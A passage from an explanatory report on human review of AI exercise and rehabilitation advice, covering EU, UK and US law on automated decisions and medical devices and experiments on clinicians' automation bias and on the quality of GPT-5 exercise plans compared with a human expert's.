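Software can also be high-risk because of the decisions it informs. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. A European public insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to end rehabilitation might therefore come under the high-risk rules even if the tool were not a medical device.

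An ordinary fitness app has lighter duties. A chatbot must generally make clear that users are dealing with AI, and a gym that uses one must support its staff's AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy but now only have to take measures to support it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

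The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies.

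The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer makes a system high-risk, unless its failure could endanger health or safety. This change would probably benefit a tool that books physiotherapy appointments, but probably not one that sets a heart patient's exercise intensity.

Medical-device makers lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where those rules would not apply directly. The final text did not move the devices. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements therefore still apply directly.

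In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed exempting medical devices from the high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to introduce specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). If lawmakers adopt this proposal before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 in their present form may never apply to a rehabilitation app.

### Automated decisions in Europe and the UK

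The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any service that processes Europeans' health data, including fitness apps. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, with exceptions such as when the person explicitly consents. A suggested workout that the user can ignore probably doesn't have such an effect, but ending someone's cover for rehabilitation probably does.

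The word "solely" in the GDPR gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. People may then lose the specific right to challenge an automated decision, even if the reviewer only clicked "approve". They can still ask what data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected, so Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they worry that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part.

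The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the judgment to mean that this can be true even when an employee has real power to decide differently. They conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

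The NaviHealth doctor in Frances Walter's case had the power to reach a different conclusion. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a European court could still ask how much the algorithm's prediction had determined the result. The court would have trouble finding out. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

The UK has a more explicit test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data.

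A physiotherapist who approves plans without reading them would probably fail this test, if the plans counted as significant decisions. The outcome is less clear for one who reads each plan for a minute but never opens the referral letter. Parliament did not specify how much time or knowledge makes involvement meaningful.

### Device rules in the United States

Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical-device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

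A program that labelled its heart-rate zone "estimated from age, medication not considered" would be more likely to qualify for the exemption than one that showed only the numbers. But the exemption depends on what the software lets a physiotherapist review, and it doesn't require her clinic to give her time for that review.

Software for patients or carers cannot use this exemption, because Congress limited it to software for health professionals. The limit makes sense, since a patient who sees "220 − age" may not know that beta-blockers make it unreliable. Patient software can still avoid device regulation if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease, because Congress exempted such software separately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products, such as video games that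 motivate people to do physiotherapy exercises at home.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support and general wellness. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a professional one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, was a medical device, because the agency was concerned that a single answer would encourage automation bias. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable when there is only one good answer, but a physiotherapist can usually set exercise intensity in more than one way.

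The new wellness guidance gives makers of wearables more freedom. A watch that estimates blood pressure without a cuff can now count as a wellness product if its maker does not offer the reading for medical purposes. In July 2025 the FDA had warned the wearable company Whoop that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. A wellness product may also suggest that the user see a health professional when a reading is unusual. This could involve a doctor, but only if the user follows the suggestion.

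### Licensed and unlicensed experts

In the UK, only people registered with the Health and Care Professions Council may call themselves physiotherapists, and every US state licenses physical therapists. Practitioners in both countries must work within their competence, and a regulator can stop them from practising. None of these rules requires a gym to hire a licensed professional to review AI training plans.

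Anyone in the UK can call themselves a personal trainer, and no US state requires trainers to have a licence. Many hold certificates from private organisations, and employers or insurers may require one. Exercise physiologists are often unlicensed too, although Louisiana licenses those who work with patients. France, however, requires paid sports instructors to have a recognised qualification and register with the authorities.

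When a company advertises plans "reviewed by experts", customers should therefore ask what kind of expert it employs. A licence does not show that someone understands the software, and an experienced strength coach may be better than a doctor at judging a barbell programme. But if an unlicensed coach repeatedly approves dangerous plans, there may be no professional register to remove him from, so even if his gym dismisses him, he can start work at another one.

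### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

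In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own computer was driving, a decision Vasquez did not make. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though the company paid compensation in a settlement with Herzberg's family.

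Liability in healthcare could divide in a similar way. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors are ultimately responsible for how they use AI and should be accountable for any harm. This supports Elish's concern, because a medical board can discipline a doctor but has no power over a software company. A doctor who didn't choose the software or decide how many patients she sees may still have to explain why she followed the software's advice.

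Rules on compensation spread responsibility more widely. Clinics are often liable for their employees' negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries caused by defective software without proving that its maker was negligent. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues note that it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies another reason to claim that they had a human in the loop.

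Responsibility is especially unclear when software changes a plan after the expert has approved it. *Ethical examination of AI coaches* (Li, Bian and Wu, 2026) describes a system in which a human coach can review an athlete's plan online before training. During the session, the AI monitors the athlete's heart rate and movement and adjusts the number of sets or the intensity by itself. The athlete could therefore be injured in a set that the AI added after the coach approved the plan. Li and colleagues warn that unclear responsibility makes it harder for injured people to seek justice.

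The AI Act does not settle this either. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) uses the example of a specialist who accepts an overconfident AI's reading of a bone marrow sample. The Act requires traceability and monitoring, but Gitau finds that it leaves open how the clinician, the developer and the hospital should share responsibility. Good logs would at least show whether the coach or the software added the extra set.

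### Would a signature be enough?

The American decision-support exemption depends on whether a professional could review the advice, so it does not require even a signature. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a signature should not be enough, but a clinic that relied on one might go unpunished if nobody inspected its review process. The privacy association IAPP reports that organisations often present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show that a physiotherapist has authority over exercise plans, but not that she has time to read them.

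A signature alone should also fail the UK's test of meaningful involvement, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it a weak defence under the GDPR. But a patient would first have to suspect that the reviewer signed without really checking the advice, and then find evidence of it, when the approval record might contain only a name and a time.

Professional rules can make a physiotherapist answerable for a plan she signs. If her clinic gives her too little time to check plans, she has good reason to refuse to approve the unchecked ones and to put her objection in writing. An unlicensed coach at an ordinary gym may have no legal duty to review the plan.

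## Do experts notice when the advice is wrong, and do explanations help?

Laws on human oversight assume that a competent reviewer can usually recognise bad advice. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the experiment closest to exercise prescription. Five occupational therapists and two physiotherapists judged how well stroke patients moved an arm, with help from an AI that was usually wrong. The therapists averaged almost 13 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation. Ten students with no such experience did the same task.

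### Stroke therapists and a model that was usually wrong

Participants watched videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated range of motion (here, how close the hand came to the mouth) and compensation (unnecessary movement elsewhere, such as leaning the trunk). They first rated each video on their own, then saw the AI's rating with an explanation and gave a final rating.

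The AI was a real neural network trained on 300 videos of 15 stroke patients. It did well in development, but Lee and Chew deliberately chose cases where it was right only three times out of eight. Participants judged eight cases with each of two kinds of explanation.

The feature explanation showed the three measurements that most influenced the AI's score, such as the largest shoulder angle, on a chart comparing the patient's two arms. The what-if, or counterfactual, explanation kept this chart and added a sentence about what would have to change for the AI to give a different score. For example, the score might have dropped from full to limited range of motion if the shoulder and elbow had moved through smaller angles. Lee and Chew expected this to make people examine the score more critically.

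They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the task is to spot patients who lean, precision is the share of the patients a therapist picks out who really do lean, and recall is the share of all leaning patients whom the therapist picks out:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 patients lean, and a therapist identifies 8 patients as leaning but is right about only 6. Precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60, so F1 is 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. A therapist who said everyone leaned would have perfect recall but poor precision.

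When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse than they had done alone:

| Fall in F1 after wrong AI advice | Feature explanation | What-if explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Laypeople | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

The therapists resisted the wrong advice better than the students, but some still abandoned a correct rating they had made a minute earlier. When wrong advice came with feature explanations, the therapists also agreed slightly more with one another. Clinics should be careful about treating agreement between two reviewers as a sign of quality, because both may have followed the same wrong advice.

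Participants gave the version with feature explanations an average trust score of 73.78 out of 100, compared with 45.20 for the what-if version. Both versions were right 37.5% of the time, so the feature explanation chart alone made the AI seem about twice as reliable as it was.

What-if explanations may have helped therapists reject wrong advice largely by making them more suspicious of all advice. Seven therapists saw 35 wrong and 21 right outputs in each version. With what-if explanations, they rejected 11 more of the wrong outputs (31 percentage points) and 6 more of the right ones (29 points). The students' rejections rose more selectively, by 56 points for wrong advice and 13 points for right advice. These counts compare final answers between the two versions, not each person's answers before and after the advice, so differences between the videos may explain part of the change.

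The what-if version also took therapists longer, at 70 seconds per decision instead of 49, and each decision covered only one arm movement. At that pace, the physiotherapist with 72 seconds for an entire exercise plan would spend nearly all of it on a single movement.

Seven therapists and one exercise are too few for precise estimates, and Lee and Chew took a single therapist's ratings as the correct answers. In a later study, *From Dyad to Triad*, Rajpura and Meena (2026) interviewed three stroke survivors and three family caregivers about what rehabilitation technology should explain to them. They found that one patient wanted a short report and another wanted a score for every task, but they did not test whether anyone caught an error. No experiment like Lee and Chew's appears to exist for coaches or personal trainers, so the remaining evidence comes from doctors and radiographers.

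### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission), according to van Zyl (2026) in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known experiment on errors of commission, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

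| Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures do not include how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. But if they had ignored the advice, and the images were equally difficult, the two columns would be about the same.

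Doctors may be just as vulnerable to wrong advice from people as from AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A physiotherapist might therefore approve the wrong heart-rate zone for the man on the beta-blocker just as readily if a senior colleague had written it.

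Training in AI does not necessarily stop doctors from being misled by wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases, and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

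Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Sánchez rightly concludes that the training failed to prevent the effect, which doesn't show that training is useless. A clinic should still not assume that a 20-hour course will make its physiotherapists safe reviewers.

Some experts assess a case correctly but then follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) rated breast images and separately chose what to do for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The physiotherapist could make the same mistake by writing "takes a beta-blocker" in her notes and then approving a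 target heart rate of 112 to 128 beats a minute.

AI advice can also change an expert's confidence without changing the answer, an effect that a record of final decisions would not show. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes kept their rating of a mammogram but became more or less sure of it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

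### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The most encouraging result comes from a task that resembles exercise prescription in that doctors set a dose for a patient in front of them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

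Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary reports 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. Asking would probably have protected the patient if a senior doctor was free to answer.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had just stopped.

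Festor and colleagues also measured how far the AI moved each doctor's own prescription:

Influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose the physiotherapist would have set an upper limit of 104 beats a minute, sees the app's 128 and settles on 116. She has overridden the app, but her limit is still too high. She moved 12 of the 24 beats towards the app's figure, so the influence is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

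In the simulation, the doctors were good at refusing to let a machine give an unsafe dose, but safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in how much they influenced the doctors' own prescriptions. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have limited the harm.

The catch rate would probably be lower in a clinic. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the result. The doctors were also under no time pressure, with about seven minutes allowed for each patient. A heart-rate zone of 112 to 128 looks ordinary for a 60-year-old, and a physiotherapist with about a minute is less likely to question it.

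### Missing what the system did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen is obviously wrong. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

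This comparison is more informative than the one between correct and wrong advice because it includes the same readers' unaided performance. The readers could apparently find many of these cancers on their own but overlooked them when the AI had marked nothing. Perhaps they treated unmarked areas as already checked. The study was small, and its researchers included unusually many AI errors in the test, so the drop may differ in size in routine screening.

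Exercise services could easily create the same problem. Suppose software marks 12 of 200 plans a week as "high risk" but misses the plan for the man on the beta-blocker, because it has no record of his medication. The physiotherapist may then give his plan less attention than if the software had marked nothing.

### Learning from patients' results

An expert who follows wrong advice might still correct herself after seeing how her patients do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with an invented disease and drug. Doctors saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

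The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. A doctor could discover this by comparing recovery with and without treatment:

Effectiveness = recovery rate with treatment − recovery rate without treatment

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug's effect was 50 percentage points (70% − 20%). In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect (70% − 70%). At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

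| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made it harder to notice that the drug wasn't helping. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and left about 7 untreated, of whom about 5 recovered. The recovery rates were the same, but it is easy to mistake 16 recoveries after treatment for proof that a drug works and to overlook the small untreated group.

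A coach could make the same mistake if an app labelled some runners as good responders to interval training. He would give those runners more intervals, watch many of them get faster and conclude that the label was right. He would rarely find out how they would have done on steady running, or how the other runners would have done on intervals.

Vinas and colleagues warn against applying their numbers directly to clinics, because real doctors know something about the disease and can consult a patient's history. It can also be sensible to defer to a classification system when facing an unknown illness, and nobody had told the doctors whether researchers had validated this one. That could justify their early treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 results.

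In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitudes to AI did not significantly affect which patients they treated, and neither did their views of this system's reliability. Asking reviewers whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to predict who will follow its mistakes.

### What experience protects against

Experience seems to help most when experts can judge the case with their own eyes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 without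 the AI to 14 with it.

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong advice less than the aneurysm readers did, giving the correct rating less than half the time after receiving it. They still did more than twice as well as inexperienced radiologists. The correct answer may be less clear-cut in one task than in the other, but there were so few aneurysm readers that chance could also explain some of the difference.

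In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. They showed 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of the arm and hand. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the students changed their minds in 33% of cases and the qualified radiographers in 19%.

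However, participants used their own devices, often mobile phones, and before any AI feedback they were right only 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question. This is close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. Wrong advice might reduce accuracy more among radiographers working with proper screens.

In the intensive-care simulation, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior doctors stopped 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the seniors. When Festor and colleagues counted those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. An inexperienced physiotherapist who knows when to ask for help may therefore be as safe as an experienced one, if the clinic has someone she can ask.

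Experience did little to protect the doctors in the invented-drug experiments. They had practised for more than ten years on average, yet they showed the same pattern as members of the public in an earlier version of the study. They had no relevant knowledge to compare with the AI's labels. A coach with 20 years in strength training may similarly lack the knowledge to check an app's recommended programme for someone with kidney disease.

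Telling people about a system's weaknesses may not help much either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's view that displaying a warning about automation bias is not enough.

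These findings suggest that an experienced physiotherapist would be good at rejecting an AI's claim that a patient is moving well when she can see him leaning. She would be less likely to catch the wrong heart-rate zone, because that error depends on a drug she cannot see.

### When an explanation exposes an error

Explanations have often failed to help experts notice bad AI advice, although in theory they let an expert see when the AI's reason for an answer is bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

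Rainey and colleagues tested a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. On X-rays that showed a fracture or other abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. A heatmap doesn't show whether the coloured parts contain a fracture, so readers still have to interpret the image and may become less sure of what they saw.

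The confidence figure was not a dependable guide either. On one abnormal X-ray, the AI was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer.

Experts may also ignore explanations when they need them. Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses on 19 of the doctors in their study. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations, which included the data that had most influenced the recommendation. Nor did they look more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They had already examined the patient, so they probably rejected the dose because it clashed with their own judgement. If so, the explanations contributed little to the 83% catch rate.

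Many explanations are themselves estimates. A separate program often produces the list of important features or the heatmap after the AI has made its prediction. Sánchez points out that these explanations do not reproduce the AI's calculation, can change after a small change in the data, and can contradict one another for the same prediction. The expert may therefore be checking a plausible account of the AI's answer instead of the real reason for it.

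An explanation is more likely to expose an error when the expert can check part of it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared AI models that show their reasoning in text. In 50 cases, physicians rejected the reasoning of a model that can use software tools because it was circular or contained invented information, and in 49 of those cases they also did not rank the model's final answer first. Physicians made fewer errors of trust with this model than with one that reasoned without tools, but they still trusted some wrong answers from both. The study measured which answers physicians said they would rely on, so it does not show what they would do with a patient.

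The same principle can be applied to the man on the beta-blocker. A feature explanation might read "most important factor: age". This is true, and it sounds reassuring because age does affect heart rate. A what-if explanation could state how old he would have to be for the app to lower his upper limit to 104 beats a minute:

0.80 × (220 − 90) = 104

The app would give him the safer limit only if he were 90, and seeing this might prompt the physiotherapist to ask why only age can change the result. But she would still have to work out what is missing, which she could read directly in the note "medication not considered". Nobody appears to have compared these two kinds of explanation for exercise plans, so a clinic that wants to use one should first test it on plans with errors added on purpose.

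### What artificial tests can show

Most of these experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make, because researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chew | Therapists and students | Real model, selected cases | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors | Language model with inserted errors | 3 of 6 (50%) |
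| Rainey and colleagues | Radiographers and students | Real model | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors | Researchers | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Researchers | 12 of 40 (30%) |

By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a real model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Some real systems do perform poorly, however. Rainey and colleagues' model performed well in the laboratory but failed on ordinary hospital X-rays, and an exercise app could fail in the same way with patients unlike those in its training data.

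A high error rate can distort a study's results in either direction. It exaggerates the total harm, because participants have more bad advice to follow. But it may also make them more suspicious than they would be at work. In the radiography study, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, after only three examinations each. A physiotherapist whose software is right 97 times out of 100 has little reason to become suspicious, so she may be more likely to follow the three errors.

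When researchers make up the advice, they can control exactly how wrong it is, but their errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. Participants also know that no patient will suffer, which might make them less careful than usual, although some may try harder because researchers are watching.

The experiments therefore give a wide range for d, the share of unsafe plans that a reviewer catches. The share of all plans that are unsafe and still reach patients is:

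e × (1 − d)

where e is the share of plans that are unsafe. In the earlier example, 10 of 200 plans a week were unsafe, so e is 0.05. If the physiotherapist caught 83% of them, like the intensive-care doctors, 1.7 unsafe plans a week would reach patients. If she caught 45.5%, the rate at which very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings after wrong advice, the number would be about 5.5. For an error as inconspicuous as the missing beta-blocker, the higher number seems the safer one to plan for.

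## Does adding an expert improve the advice?

The benefit of an expert's review depends on how good the AI's plans already are. If one plan in a thousand is unsafe, even a perfect reviewer has little to correct, and a fallible one might make some good plans worse. If one in five is unsafe, even a mediocre reviewer could prevent many injuries. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI exercise plans are unsafe, but researchers have begun to compare AI plans with those written by professionals.

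### How good are AI exercise plans?

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity* (Sortino, Trovato and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing the same exercise programme. Adapted physical activity is exercise tailored to people with a chronic disease, a disability or another condition that needs professional attention. An orthopaedic doctor supplied five real prescriptions for patients with scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), low back pain, osteoporosis (fragile bones), a high risk of falls, and osteoarthritis in the leg.

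A kinesiologist (a specialist in human movement) with more than ten years' experience wrote one programme for each patient. A kinesiologist with less than two years' experience wrote a second with help from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and GPT-5 wrote a third alone. Each programme covered a month, with two one-hour sessions a week. 135 professionals, including doctors, physiotherapists and kinesiologists, each scored the programmes for one condition, without knowing who had written them or that AI was involved.

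| Average score out of 5 | Expert | Novice with GPT-5 | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 4.35 | 3.96 | 3.38 |
| Low back pain | 4.67 | 4.35 | 3.73 |
| Osteoporosis | 4.58 | 4.02 | 3.78 |
| High risk of falls | 4.54 | 4.36 | 3.88 |
| Osteoarthritis | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.48 |

GPT-5's programmes were passable, but the raters had doubts about their safety. For osteoarthritis, they gave GPT-5 3.52 for safety and the expert 4.64. GPT-5 repeatedly wrote generic programmes that did not fit the doctor's request closely enough. It came closest to the expert on preventing falls, and Sortino and colleagues suggest this is because such programmes are highly standardised. If they are right, AI plans are weakest for the patients who most need an individual plan.

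The novice's scores are the closest thing to direct evidence that a person improves AI exercise advice. This inexperienced professional, working with GPT-5, did significantly better than GPT-5 alone for every condition except osteoporosis. However, one novice and one expert wrote all the human programmes, so the results may reflect those two people more than their professions. The study also had no novice working without AI, so it can't show how much GPT-5 helped the novice, if at all.

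GPT-5 received one standard prompt and no corrections, and a coach who spent ten minutes correcting its plan might get a better one. The raters also judged the programmes on paper and no patient followed them, so a safety score of 3.52 can't be converted into a number of injuries.

Dergaa and colleagues report that in an earlier test of GPT-4's exercise prescriptions, the model gave generic advice, progressed exercises inappropriately and did not take enough account of medical reasons to avoid an exercise. It also gave different answers when they repeated a question. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but inconsistency is a particular problem for oversight, because a physiotherapist who approves one plan learns little about the plan the same patient might get the next day.

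AI does better on written questions about rehabilitation. *AI-Powered Physiotherapy* (Michou, Fouras and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with those of 90 final-year physiotherapy students in Greece. The 60 questions covered back pain, multiple sclerosis, frozen shoulder and knee osteoarthritis. Two experienced physiotherapists generally gave the AI answers higher marks, except on the diagnosis of frozen shoulder, where the difference was not significant.

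The students were at a disadvantage, since they had 90 minutes for all 60 questions and no books. Michou and colleagues also concede that their marking criteria may have favoured long, well-structured answers. Still, the result fits with the orthopaedic study, because a language model can answer questions about the guidelines for knee osteoarthritis better than a student does and still write a poor plan for a particular patient.

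### What the expert can see

The expert in the orthopaedic study wrote better programmes than GPT-5 did from the same written description of each patient, without examining anyone. A physiotherapist in a clinic can also watch the patient move.

Suppose a woman with a sore knee does ten squats by shifting most of her weight to the other leg. Her app counts ten repetitions and adds two more next week. A physiotherapist in the room would see this compensatory movement. A camera could catch some of it, since the model in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment rated such movements from video. But a phone propped up at home may not have her sore knee in view.

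Pain is harder to measure. An app can ask for a score from 0 to 10, and many patients will answer honestly. But a patient who wants to get back to football may say "two" while holding his breath and gripping the rail, and a physiotherapist can see that the score is too low. Some patients, though, might admit more pain to a chatbot than to a professional they want to please.

Unreported medication should be the easiest omission to prevent, because an app can ask about medication every time. But if the patient doesn't know the name of his tablets, a physiotherapist can telephone his doctor or ask him to bring in the box.

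Dergaa and colleagues warn that problems with motivation and adherence may go unaddressed when people use AI agents without human support. A watch can record that a patient missed three exercise sessions but not that he is afraid of another heart attack. A chatbot could ask why he stopped, but if the reason is fear, a session supervised by a physiotherapist may help him more than another message.

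Only an expert who meets the patient has these advantages. A physiotherapist who approves plans from a queue can't watch the patient squat or notice them holding their breath, and may have less information than an app that asked the patient questions that morning. A service that promises expert review should therefore say whether the expert sees the patient or only the plan.

### The Apple Watch false alarm

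Doctors can also correct AI advice that overstates a health risk. Hiltzik's *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* describes a 2026 test by Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, who gave ChatGPT ten years of his Apple Watch data. ChatGPT's warning about his heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who told him he was in excellent health. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, reviewed the data and called the warning "baseless". Topol also doubted the health grade that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave Fowler.

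One columnist's experience can't show how often this happens, and Topol told Hiltzik that much of the technology would eventually be great. But a false alarm does harm even when a doctor corrects it, because it takes up an appointment and frightens a healthy person. Someone without a cardiologist might stop exercising, which would probably be worse for their heart than ignoring the chatbot.

### When AI does better alone

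An expert who knows things the AI does not can still make its advice worse, because she may reject good plans as well as bad ones. Her overall effect depends on which she rejects more often.

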